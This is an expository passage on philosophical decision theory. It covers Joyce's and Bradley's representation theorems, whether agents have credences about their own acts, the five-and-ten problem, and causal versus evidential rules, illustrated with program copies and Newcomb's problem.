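Joyce's own solution is to describe the agent with two rankings. A preference ranking records which propositions it would rather learn, and a confidence ranking records which it considers more likely. Following Bruno de Finetti, he requires the confidence ranking to be complete and transitive, to rank T strictly above the impossible proposition, and to keep its order when we add the same incompatible proposition to both sides of a comparison. He takes two further conditions from C. Villegas. The first is that if each finite disjunction of a sequence of propositions is no more likely than Y, neither is the infinite disjunction. The second is that every proposition more likely than the impossible one has a strictly less likely part that is also more likely than the impossible one. Villegas proved that exactly one probability function represents such a ranking.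 Given that function, the agent's preferences determine desirability except for its zero and unit.

The drawback is that we can no longer derive beliefs from preferences, though Joyce thinks we never could. If an agent's preferences are bounded, there are some pairs of propositions whose relative likelihood they don't determine. The agent could then violate the laws of probability, by considering X likelier than Y and also "not X" likelier than "not Y", without violating any axiom about preference. If an agent had only the beliefs its preferences reveal, an agent with mild desires couldn't hold some opinions that it could hold if its desires were stronger. Joyce finds this absurd, since a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely.

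Joyce also denies that Savage's theorem does better. To derive unique probabilities, it requires pairs of prospects whose outcomes are exactly equally desirable in any two events we compare, even if one event is wonderful and the other terrible. Joyce thinks such prospects often do not exist.

The extra information may be less than a whole confidence ranking. Once we know all the preferences and have set the zero and unit, only c is unknown, and one suitable fact about belief determines it. In the first example, the probabilities of doing X and not doing X are 0.5(1 + c) and 0.5(1 − c), so if the agent considers the two options equally likely, c must be 0. In the example of the two paths, it would be enough to know that the agent considers its path independent of the world. Comparing two propositions with the same V would not help, because the transformation multiplies both probabilities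 by the same factor.

For a trained program, this fact has to come from a source other than its preferences, such as its reports or internal workings. Meacham and Weisberg's objection to inferring mental states from preferences then applies to a much smaller gap. But the evidence about that one belief has to be good, because an error in it would affect the probability of every proposition that is better or worse than T.

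### Adding conditionals

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, derives unique probabilities from preferences alone by letting the agent rank conditionals such as "if f, then g" as well as ordinary propositions. A compound conditional, "if f, then g, and if not f, then h", resembles a Savage act that gives g in one state and h in the other. Bradley's theorem gives it the desirability

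P(f)U(f and g) + P(not f)U(not f and h).

The weights are the probabilities of f and "not f" themselves, so preferences between conditionals carry information that preferences between ordinary propositions lack. Suppose that, on the first description in the first example, an event E has probability 0.5 whether or not the agent does X, "I do X and E" is worth 1.5, and "I do not do X and not E" is worth −1.5. The conditional "if I do X, then E, and if I do not do X, then not E" is then worth 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × −1.5 = 0, the same as T. On the second description, the two conjunctions are worth 6/7 and −6, so the conditional is worth 0.75 × 6/7 + 0.25 × −6 = −6/7, which is worse than T. The agent's preference between this conditional and T therefore shows which description is wrong, whereas its preference between the disjunction of the two conjunctions and T does not, because the disjunction is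 worth 0 on both descriptions.

Bradley concludes that Savage and Jeffrey are not rivals, because their formulas apply to different prospects. In the example of the two copies, Jeffrey's formula gives "the first copy is nice" a value of 4.5 and "the first copy is nasty" a value of 1.6. The formula for conditionals gives "if the second copy is nice, the first is nice, and if the second is nasty, the first is nice" a value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and gives the corresponding proposition about being nasty a value of 4. One agent can have all four attitudes, so the enlarged algebra has room for both the ranking that favours "nice" and the one that favours "nasty".

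This requires an unusual logic. In classical logic, a sentence of the form "if f, then g, and if not f, then g" is equivalent to g, but here the two can have different desirabilities. Bradley also accepts Adams' Thesis, on which the probability of "if f, then g" is the conditional probability of g given f. David Lewis and others proved that this thesis leads to contradictions if conditionals obey the ordinary laws of probability. Many philosophers therefore reject the thesis, but Bradley keeps it and denies that the logic of conditionals is Boolean.

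The enlarged ranking still excludes some conditionals. A conditional whose two parts contradict each other, such as "if the second copy is nasty, both are nice", counts as impossible, and the agent does not rank it. But the agent must rank "if the second copy is nice, the first is nice, and if the second is nasty, the first is nasty", even though the first copy cannot see the second's choice. This makes sense as a piece of news, but Bradley acknowledges that choices reflect attitudes to conditionals only indirectly.

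The theorem also relies on stronger axioms than Bolker's. One is a version of independence. If f and g are incompatible, the agent's preference between two consequences of f must not depend on what would happen if g were true. Another guarantees "neutral prospects", which serve as fair coins because they are as likely as not and make no difference to how much the agent likes the propositions they accompany. Bradley also needs a mitigation condition, which he admits is far from weak. It requires that, for any two propositions, some further circumstance would make the first exactly as good as the second, however bad the first is on its own.

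A further assumption is that for any two prospects there is another whose desirability is the sum of theirs, and that every prospect has a counterpart of equal and opposite desirability. Taken literally, this makes desirability unbounded above and below, since we can keep adding a good prospect to itself. Unbounded desirability makes the probabilities unique even without conditionals. Bradley notes that the assumption could be restricted to prospects within certain bounds, though this would complicate the proof.

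## Giving the agent probabilities for its own acts

In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, an agent that ranks "I do X" also gives it a probability, called an act credence. Savage's agent has no act credences. In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, they affect the rest of the ranking. The proposition T, which is always true, was worth 3.05 when the first program copy gave being nice a probability of 0.5. If the copy gives being nice a probability of 0.9, T is worth 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 4.21. A proposition worth 4 is better than T in the first case and worse in the second.

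Some philosophers count this as a point in Savage's favour. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that it is absurd to give someone subjective probabilities for things under their own control. Isaac Levi summed this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, on which an agent choosing between acts does not give any of them probability 0 or 1, from a strong version, on which it gives them no probabilities at all. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), adds that Spohn and the economist Itzhak Gilboa present the thesis mainly as a rule for theorists, who should not model rational agents as having credences about their own acts. Most defenders apply the thesis only to the choice an agent is making now, and let it predict its past and future acts and everyone else's.

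The strong version would leave large gaps in an embedded agent's beliefs. Suppose the first copy expects the second to match its act with probability 0.9, whichever act it chooses, and gives an overall probability q that the second copy will be nice. The laws of probability then fix the first copy's credence that it will be nice itself at (q − 0.1)/0.8, which is 0.75 if q is 0.7. A copy without credences about its own acts therefore can't have an overall probability for the other copy's act either. Hájek makes the same point about a person whose twin faces the same decision. He also applies it to a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq who knows that his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq.

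The evidential rule might still work without act probabilities, because it uses only the probabilities of consequences given acts. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have these conditional probabilities and no others, though too many of them can determine the probabilities of its acts. For example, if the first copy also thinks that it will be nice with probability 0.9 given that the second is, and 0.1 given that the second is not, the four conditional probabilities together imply that each copy is nice with probability 0.5. Bolker's theorem would not hold without act probabilities, because it requires the agent to rank T and every disjunction of its acts, and the desirabilities of these depend on the probabilities of the acts.

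### What a bet on one's own act reveals

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that betting rates can measure credences. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if it rains, their betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45.

Suppose an agent can go left, which is worth 10, or right, which is worth 9. Someone offers it a bet that costs 0.5 and pays 2 if the agent goes right. Taking the bet and going right yields 9 + 2 − 0.5 = 10.5, which is more than the 10 it gets by refusing the bet and going left. The table compares this bet with two others.

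| Bet on going right | Price ÷ prize | Value of betting and going right | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Costs 0.5, pays 2** | 0.25 | 10.5 | accept |
| **Costs 0.25, pays 1** | 0.25 | 9.75 | refuse |
| **Costs 5, pays 6.5** | 0.77 | 10.5 | accept |

If the agent's choices reflected a credence, it would respond the same way to two bets with the same ratio of price to prize. Instead, it accepts any bet whose prize exceeds its price by more than 1, the difference in value between left and right. We can therefore infer from the highest price it will pay how much it prefers left, but not how likely it thinks it is to go right.

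In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) trace the problem to Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, which defined credences, or degrees of belief, by choices between gambles. They compare the agent's options to a bank of switches that it sets on or off, revealing its credences by the pattern of settings. A gamble on a switch's own position only adds a reward for setting it that way, so it reveals no credence about that position. If credences are by definition what such choices reveal, an agent has none for the acts it is choosing between.

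In Levi's version, the agent is offered a bet that pays 1 if it takes the better act, going left. It means to go left anyway, so it loses nothing even if the bet costs the full 1. Its betting rate for going left is therefore 1, which leaves 0 for going right. Levi also holds that an act is not available to an agent that is certain it will not perform it. So going right was never an option, and in general the only options available to the agent are the ones it ought to choose. Principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi rejects act credences in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). He claims they are useless in deliberation if the agent can't use them to work out expected values, not that they are incoherent.

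### Separating credences from bets

Rabinowicz objects that the betting argument assumes the agent is sure to go right once it has taken the bet. Suppose instead that the agent gives going right after betting a probability of r, and is sure it would go left without the bet. If it bets and then goes left, it ends up with 9.5, so betting is worth 10.5r + 9.5(1 − r) = 9.5 + r. That exceeds 10 only if r is above 0.5. The weak thesis also forbids this certainty about what one will do next.

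Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. The agent will probably go left without the bet, but probably right once someone offers it, so the offer changes the probability we wanted to measure. Rabinowicz accepts that betting rates therefore can't measure act credences, but concludes that credences are not the same thing as betting rates. Hájek agrees, and gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake. He has the credence even though the bet would fail to measure it.

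Rabinowicz objects to Levi's argument that someone can be willing to do two things together but unwilling to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but should not accelerate if there is any doubt about the lane change. Similarly, an agent might be willing to go left and pay 1 for the bet, yet unwilling to pay 1 for the bet on its own. Levi replies that the agent controls both parts and can choose the combination. He adds that an agent merely waiting to see which way it goes can have a credence about that, but is not deliberating. Hájek disputes a different step. He argues that an agent may be certain that it will choose the best option without yet knowing which option that is, and that finding out is the point of deliberating.

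Rabinowicz also describes a way to measure an agent's credence in its own act without influencing the act. The agent promises to trade, at a stated price, a bet that pays 2 if the agent goes right, but someone else decides whether it buys or sells. It has no idea which, so it gains no motive to go either way. Suppose it gives going right a probability of 0.1, which makes the bet worth 0.2, and judges each deal by the worse of the two roles. At a price of 0.5 it would expect to lose 0.3 as a buyer, and at 0.1 it would expect to lose 0.1 as a seller. It expects to lose nothing in either role only if the price is 0.2. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain about what a counterparty wants, so the method has little practical use.

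### Whether act credences do anything

Spohn also gave a simpler argument that we have no reason to attribute act credences to an agent, since it picks the act it likes best, however probable that act is, and so doesn't use them in choosing. Rabinowicz replies that an agent can use them to decide which options to examine, since there is little point in considering an unattractive act that it will almost certainly not perform. Hájek points to Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, in which an agent starts with a credence for each option, raises its credence in those that look better than its current mixture of options, and repeats this until it settles. Elliott adds that something can exist without having a role in choice. In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences between events it can't influence have no role in its choices, but people do have such preferences.

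Joyce gives act credences a limited role. As Liu and Price report, he agrees with Levi that an agent should never reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he thinks an agent becomes more confident that it will decide on an act as the act looks better, and that this confidence helps cause the act. Such beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. If becoming more confident that I will go left makes me more likely to do so, my confidence provides its own evidence. Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may ignore other evidence about what it is likely to do.

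Denying that agents have act credences also creates a problem. Elliott expects to choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and afterwards he will remember having chosen it. On the strong thesis, his credence has to disappear while he chooses and return a moment later, although he learns nothing that would make it disappear. The standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence does not allow this. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that every real agent has such gaps. They imagine the detective Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it and is now thinking over new evidence. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, and there is no new figure yet. This is a fair defence of gaps in people's beliefs, but it is less help in applying the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which has to rank the agent's acts at the moment of choice, when the gap occurs.

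### A dispute about words and about access to one's own mind

Liu and Price think much of the disagreement is verbal. Joyce counts a half-formed intention to go left as a partial belief that one will go left. Ramsey would have called it an intention and said the belief comes only after the decision. Both accept that the state has a degree and a content, and that ordinary evidence about the agent's habits does not govern it.

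Liu and Price also think that the thesis contains some truth, which they explain with Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether I believed yesterday that it would rain, I look for evidence about my state of mind. If they ask whether I believe that it is raining now, I consider the weather. The question about my present belief is "transparent", meaning that I answer it by answering a question about the world. Liu and Price argue that the same is true of action. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order it. While you are still deciding, you can answer the second question only by answering the first. If she asks what you expect to order tomorrow, you can make an ordinary prediction.

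Other writers also allow an agent to predict its own acts but caution it about how to use the prediction. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, borrows an example from Berislav Marušić about someone who has kept 30% of their past exercise resolutions and is considering training for a marathon. Someone else trains reliably but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but sticking to the training is up to the first person in a way that winning the lottery is not up to the second. Vavova therefore thinks it would be a mistake to treat the two figures alike when deciding what to do. Self-predictions still matter, for example because a smoker who wants to quit can learn from them that support will be necessary. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a general ban on using self-prediction in deliberation,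 but holds that what we would do if fully rational and strong-willed still matters to some extent, even when we know we will fall short. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) defends the distinction between predicting an act and deciding on it with the case of a student who has volunteered for an experiment. Neuroscientists who control the student's thoughts through a brain implant announce that they will send the student for a walk at lunchtime, so the student can predict the walk without having decided on it.

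Whether we call the state a belief or an intention matters little for the choice of framework. Jeffrey and Bolker's theorem requires a number for "I do X" that combines with the agent's other probabilities in the usual way. Joyce's partial beliefs about decisions can supply that number, but Ramsey's intentions can do so only if we also treat them as probabilities.

### Systems that can model themselves

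The arguments apply differently when the agent is a program that can run or inspect a model of itself. The betting argument still holds if we can only observe the program's choices, because its response to a bet on its own act depends on the same gap in value. But an engineer has other evidence, such as the program's stated predictions, and researchers have begun to measure how well language models predict their own behaviour.

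An engineer can also give a program a test that is hardly possible with people. Rabinowicz considers a bet that the agent forgets as soon as it accepts, so the bet can't affect what it does. He treats this as a fiction and notes that someone who bets and acts at the same moment has no time to forget. But if a program keeps no record between calls, an engineer can offer the bet in one call and the choice between left and right in another. The bet then measures what the program expects when it is not making the choice, and even Levi allows it to have such expectations.

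Some of the case for the thesis depends on how people happen to think. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price describe two imaginary machines that choose at random. "Total Dice Head" unplugs its processor and tosses it, so it can't consider how the toss will come out. "Partial Dice Head" tosses a small internal coin and can meanwhile give each result a probability of 0.5. Perhaps people resemble the first machine because deciding takes all their attention. But this reason does not apply to programs, which can run one process that predicts and another that chooses.

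Liu and Price would answer that the predicting process may not belong to the agent in the relevant sense. They imagine a phone assistant that predicts from your history whether you will order toast. It does not share responsibility for your decision, so its probabilities are not yours. The same is true of a self-model that only writes to a log. But if the program consults the model before acting, the prediction can change the act. If the program is written to read the model's forecast and do the opposite, any forecast it sees will be wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more general claim that we can't always predict a free agent's act in a given state, even if we have full information about the agent and the state and the agent does not choose at random.

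In Hájek's most telling example for an embedded agent, someone who knows a great deal about an agent's options, values and habits forms credences about what that agent will choose, and then discovers that they are the agent. A program could be in this position after analysing some source code and learning that the code is its own. If it gave going left a probability of 0.8 before the discovery, it seems odd for it to have no probability afterwards. Liu and Price reply that the agent can now settle the question by deciding, and that deciding displaces the prediction. This may be right about the program's point of view while it chooses, but a theorist describing the whole system still has reason to include the 0.8, because it is part of the system's model of the world and may affect what the system expects from other programs that run the same code.

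### Elliott on what Savage's structures leave out

Elliott argues that letting the states in Savage's framework depend on the agent's acts would not give the agent credences about those acts. In any theorem built on Savage's structures, the probabilities attach to events, which are sets of states. If even one state is compatible both with the agent's performing an act and with its not performing it, then no set of states corresponds to the proposition that it performs the act. There must be such a state, because otherwise the agent would have no acts to compare. The same reasoning applies to outcomes. If whether I eat dinner tomorrow depends partly on what I do, some state leaves it open, so "I eat dinner tomorrow" is not an event. Elliott finds the same problem in a 1971 theorem by Duncan Luce and David Krantz, which explicitly drops the requirement that states be independent of acts.

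The three tables for the program copies illustrate this.

| States | Propositions with a probability | Propositions without one |
|---|---|---|
| **What the second copy does** | the second is nice | the first is nice; the copies match |
| **Whether the copies match** | the copies match | the first is nice; the second is nice |
| **What both copies do** | all of these | none of these, but no state allows two acts |

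If the states are "match" and "differ", the first copy has a credence of 0.9 that the copies match but no credence about what the other copy will do. Only the last set of states covers everything, and it leaves no choice to assess.

Elliott mainly criticizes the argument that rational agents have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. Savage's theorem can establish this at most for beliefs about events, so the agent's other beliefs might be incoherent. We could extend the probability function to cover acts and outcomes, but extensions that break the laws of probability would fit the agent's preferences as well as extensions that obey them. Elliott also doubts that Savage's probabilities are reliable even as a partial account of belief. If we need evidence other than preferences to find out what an agent believes about its acts, that evidence could also bear on what it believes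 about events.

He thinks that Jeffrey's theorem may be little better, for three reasons. Its algebra includes propositions about acts and outcomes, but nothing guarantees that it contains exactly the propositions the agent has beliefs about. The theorem also assumes preferences between arbitrary propositions. These preferences are states of mind, not dispositions to choose, so the theorem is less useful to anyone who hopes to explain belief in terms of behaviour. Finally, theorists have adapted Savage's framework to many kinds of agent that do not maximize expected utility, but have done this much less with Jeffrey's.

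These objections matter most when the theorem is used to define belief or to prove that beliefs should be probabilities. Someone who only wants to describe an embedded agent can accept an algebra that omits some of the agent's beliefs, as long as it includes those about the agent's acts and whatever depends on them. The lack of theorems for other kinds of agent is a more practical problem, since a trained program may well not maximize expected utility.

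### Acts the agent is certain it will not perform

When an agent's credence in an act reaches 0, the act drops out of Bolker's ranking. If the first copy gives being nasty a probability of 0.01, V is 0.016 and the quotient V/P is 1.6. At a probability of 0.0001, V is 0.00016 and the quotient is still 1.6. At a probability of 0, V is also 0, and the quotient 0/0 is undefined. This does no harm if the agent becomes certain only after it has compared its acts, but a program that can work out its own output may become certain before then.

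Levi sees nothing to repair, because he thinks an act the agent is certain not to perform was never an option. Hájek replies that someone who has settled on red wine can still choose white, and may want to check that red is better. He would treat the probability of a consequence given an act as basic instead of defining it as a quotient. The first copy could then value being nasty at 1.6 even if it was certain to be nice. But Bolker's theorem can't yield that figure, because the act is not in the ranking, and the copy's beliefs about what will actually happen are also consistent with a value of 0 or 100.

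### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how this freedom can lead to a bad choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It has its own source code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. Before acting, the agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

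If the agent searches for long enough, it takes 5, although we would expect it to find no such proof and take 10. Let C be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". In the agent's logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

1. Suppose that C has a proof. The agent will find it and, since 5 is greater than 0, take 5.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of C is true.
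3. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of C is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. If C has a proof, therefore, C is true. The agent can prove this much from the two pieces of source code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C.
6. So C does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes 5.

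The logic is valid. "If I take 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent never takes 10, and it never takes 10 because it has proved that statement. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and point out that more learning or thinking would not correct it. They admit that the example favours 5, because the agent takes 5 if it finds a proof and 10 otherwise. An agent that acted on whichever comparison it proved first could take either bill, depending on its search order. If it tried the shortest proofs first, it would probably do well here, because the world's code is simple enough for the agent to prove quickly that taking 10 yields 10.

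An agent can make a similar error without using any proofs. Suppose it assigns probability 0.001 to taking the $10 bill, because it thinks it would do so only if its hardware failed, and that it would then drop the money. The desirability of "I take 10" is then 0, and that of "I take 5" is 5. The agent takes the $5 bill and never gets evidence about what would happen if it took the $10 bill on purpose. Its beliefs are coherent and its preferences can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms, so the framework does not prevent this error, although it lets us describe it.

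### Forcing the agent to explore

An obvious repair is to make the agent try every act. Suppose a random device makes it take 10 on one occasion in a hundred, whatever it has concluded. "I take 10" then always has a positive probability, so its desirability is defined. In the simple world of the example, the agent also receives $10 each time the device intervenes, so it can't prove that taking 10 always yields 0, and it can learn that 10 is the better choice.

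But by exploring, the agent learns only what happens when a random device picks the act. Suppose that a supervisor treats random acts as faults and takes the money back, but would let the agent keep $10 that it took deliberately. The agent then ends up with nothing whenever it explores. "I take 10" covers both the random and the deliberate cases. If the agent gives a random 10 a probability of 0.01 and a deliberate 10 a probability of 0.001, the desirability of "I take 10" is (0.01 × 0 + 0.001 × 10)/0.011 ≈ 0.91, which is far below 5. The agent would prefer taking 10 to taking 5 only if it thought that a 10 was more likely to be deliberate than random, and an agent that never takes 10 deliberately has no reason to think that.

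We could have the agent rank "I take 10 deliberately" as a separate proposition. This describes its options better, but the proposition again has probability zero if the agent is certain that it will not deliberately take 10. If the agent is not certain, its record of random acts still contains no evidence about the deliberate act.

The two program copies can go wrong in the same way without a supervisor. Suppose they are exact copies that normally choose "nice", and each has its own random device that makes it choose "nasty" 2% of the time. When the first copy is nasty, the second is nice with probability 0.98, so being nasty appears to be worth 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 1 = 6.88, compared with 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 for being nice. If the first copy learns from this record and switches to "nasty", the second does too, and being nasty is then worth only 0.02 × 7 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.12. Further exploration does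 not lead them back, because a copy that is nice at random nearly always meets a nasty partner and averages 0.02 × 5 = 0.1.

If both copies used the same random device, they would always match, and each would record 5 for being nice and 1 for being nasty. Only the source of the randomness differs between the two cases. With separate devices, neither copy could have learned from its record that if it deliberately chose differently, the other would too. Someone who follows the causal rule might still say that separate devices give the right answer, since they show what each act achieves while the other copy's act stays fixed.

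## Choosing an act when acts are also evidence

To get from an agent's ranking of propositions to a choice, a theorist has to decide which propositions describe the agent's options and which rule the agent should use to compare them.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, counts an act as available if some decision the agent could reach, perhaps with different beliefs or desires, would bring it about. A hiker at a junction can turn left or right, but someone who has fallen out of a helicopter can't avoid hitting the ground. An act can be available even if an observer could predict it from the agent's design and inputs, so the definition suits programs. Describing the act is harder. Suppose someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them on purpose. You sensibly decide to keep them open, so if they close, it will probably be by accident. "I close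 my eyes" therefore has a high expected utility under both the evidential and the causal rule, although deciding to close them would be a mistake. The calculations below assume that "the first copy is nice" and "the first copy is nasty" describe the first program copy's options well enough.

### Two calculations for the copies

Under the evidential rule, the first copy chooses the act with the highest desirability, which is being nice, worth 4.5, rather than being nasty, worth 1.6. This choice depends on how strongly the copies' acts are correlated. If the copies match with probability m, being nice is worth 5m and being nasty is worth 7 − 6m, so being nice is better only if m is above 7/11, or about 0.64.

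The causal rule instead gives the second copy the same probability p of being nice whatever the first does. Being nice is then worth 5p and being nasty 6p + 1, so being nasty is worth more for every p.

Broome calls Savage's theory the leading example of a causal decision theory, because it requires states whose probabilities do not depend on the agent's acts. A follower of Savage can refuse to apply the theory to the copies, or can treat the second copy's act as the state. With the second option, that act has a single probability p, rather than a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 depending on what the first copy does, so being nasty has the higher expected utility.

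The Jeffrey–Bolker algebra has room for all three numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version of the causal rule by David Lewis that uses "dependency hypotheses". Each is a complete hypothesis K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = P(K₁)U(K₁ and A) + … + P(Kₙ)U(Kₙ and A).

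For the copies, one hypothesis is that the second copy is nice whatever the first does, and the other is that it is nasty whatever the first does. If the first copy gives itself an even chance of being nice, each hypothesis has probability 0.5, and the two acts are worth 2.5 and 4. The evidential rule uses the same formula but replaces P(K) with P(K | A).

However, the ranking of propositions does not always determine what the causal rule recommends. Suppose an agent can bet or pass, and K is a hypothesis about something the agent can't influence. The last two columns redescribe the agent using the transformation that Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows, with a = 1 and c = 0.4.

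| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet, K true** | 0.25 | 3 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| **Bet, K false** | 0.25 | −2 | 0.05 | −10 |
| **Pass, K true** | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.625 |
| **Pass, K false** | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.625 |

Both descriptions yield the same ranking of propositions, provided that no proposition has a desirability of −2.5 or lower in the first. By the evidential rule, betting is better than passing under both descriptions. Betting is worth 0.5 and passing −0.5 in the first, and 0.42 and −0.625 in the second. By the causal rule, betting is also better in the first, with the same values. But in the second, K has probability 0.75, so betting is worth 0.75 × 1.36 − 0.25 × 10 ≈ −1.48 and passing is better. An observer who knows only the ranking can therefore predict the choice of an agent that follows the evidential rule, but not always that of an agent that follows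 the causal rule.

### Good news and good choices

Broome thinks the calculations are about different questions. In his view, you ought to be nasty to your twin, but it would be better for you, in a natural sense, if you were nice. If you learned that you were going to be nice, you would have good reason to be pleased, because your twin would probably be nice too. The 4.5 measures how good the act would be, not whether you ought to do it. Broome concludes that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory may fail as a theory of decision but works as a theory of valuation, and that causal theories cannot express this kind of value.

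He gives the example of a government deciding whether to expand the money supply. If it expands, people will probably have expected that, and the result is inflation. If it doesn't expand, people will probably have expected that too, and nothing changes. No change is better than inflation, so not expanding has the higher desirability. But if people expect no expansion, expanding raises employment, and if they expect expansion, not expanding causes a depression. Most economists who have considered the problem conclude that the government should expand, whatever people expect.

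Evidentialists reply that a decision theory should be judged partly on how well its followers do. Their usual example is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Similarly, nice copies average 4.5 and nasty ones 1.6. Causalists answer that the setup rewards irrationality, and that every nice copy would have gained 1 or 2 more by being nasty.

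According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causalist can grant that it is rational, before the prediction is made, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but deny that taking one box is itself rational. This matters more for programs than for people, because an engineer chooses which dispositions to build into a program.

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, question whether causation can settle the dispute. They adapt an example by the philosopher Michael Dummett, who imagined finding that envelopes never contain bills if he says "Click!" before opening them. Suppose saying "Click!" costs tuppence. The envelope's contents are already fixed, so a causalist would save the tuppence, but Dummett thought it rational to act on such a regularity. If causalists define causes without mentioning rational choice, for example by requiring that causes never come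 after their effects, they must explain why a rational agent should ignore a reliable correlation that doesn't fit their definition. If they define causes as whatever it is rational to do to get a result, they can't use causation to settle a disagreement about what is rational.

### A theorem for the causal rule

Evidential decision theory at first seemed to have an advantage over causal decision theory, because Bolker's theorem supported it and causal decision theory had no representation theorem. According to the encyclopedia, Brad Armendt proved one for causal decision theory in 1986. Joyce later proved a more general theorem that covers both theories.

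Joyce thinks both sides agree that an agent should evaluate each act on the supposition that it performs that act. They disagree about how supposing an act should change the agent's other beliefs. Joyce sets three conditions on P(X ∥ C), the probability of X on the supposition that C.

- For each C, the numbers P(X ∥ C) obey the laws of probability.
- P(C ∥ C) = 1.
- P(X ∥ C) is at least P(C and X).

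Ordinary conditional probability and "imaging" both meet these conditions. Imaging moves the probability of each world where C is false to the nearest worlds where C is true. For the causal rule, the nearest worlds are those where everything the act would not influence stays the same. The table shows what happens when the first copy supposes that it is nice.

| | P | Conditional probability | Imaging |
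|---|---|---|---|
| **Both nice** | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **First nice, second nasty** | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **First nasty, second nice** | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both nasty** | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging moves the 0.45 from "both nasty" to "first nice, second nasty", because the second copy's act stays the same. The utility of X on the supposition that C is

U(X ∥ C) = Σ [P(w and X ∥ C)/P(X ∥ C)] × U(w),

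where the sum runs over possibilities w that settle everything the agent cares about. The agent should choose the act A with the highest U(A ∥ A). Conditional probability gives 4.5 for being nice and 1.6 for being nasty, and imaging gives 2.5 and 4.

The formula gives the same answer however we divide the possibilities. If we suppose that the first copy is nice, imaging gives "match" and "differ" a probability of 0.5 each, so being nice is still worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. Being nasty is still worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4. Unlike Savage's framework, the causal rule therefore doesn't depend on choosing the right columns, although it does depend on choosing the right nearest worlds.

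In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) proves a Bolker-style result for agents who have probabilities and preferences under suppositions. With some qualifications, the theorem can serve as a foundation for the evidential rule if we read the suppositional probabilities as conditional probabilities, and for the causal rule if we read them as beliefs about what an act would cause. The theorem does not identify the nearest worlds. Joyce believes that the agent's causal beliefs must do that, and that we can't reduce those beliefs to conditional probabilities about propositions with no causal content.

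Evaluating acts that the agent will not perform mostly does not bring back the impossible prospects that Jeffrey and Bolker excluded, because each supposed world is consistent. The first copy never has to rank an act that makes both copies nice in a state where the second is nasty. Supposition also gives a value to acts of probability zero, as do the basic conditional probabilities that Hájek favours. Joyce's three conditions do not prevent the mistake in the five-and-ten problem, because they still allow an agent that is certain to take the $5 bill to value taking the $10 bill at 0 instead of 10.

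But an agent that looks for the nearest world can again face impossible prospects. The main example in *Can you control the past?* is a prisoner's dilemma between perfect deterministic software twins with exactly the same inputs. If one twin supposes that it cooperates and holds the other's act fixed, it may have to consider an impossible world in which the same code turns the same input into two different acts. The original copies avoid this problem because they sometimes act differently.

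### When the decision is a common cause

One way to make progress is to put the agent's decision into the causal model. Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* does this while keeping what he regards as the core of causal decision theory. He had recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but came to find it "self-pitying" to complain that the problem rewards irrationality.

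Spohn illustrates the idea with three stories about smoking. In the first, smoking causes cancer, so you should not smoke. In the second, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. You may as well smoke, because abstaining does not remove the gene. In the third, the desire to smoke causes cancer whether or not you smoke. You should then not have the desire, and if you are rational you will neither have it nor smoke.

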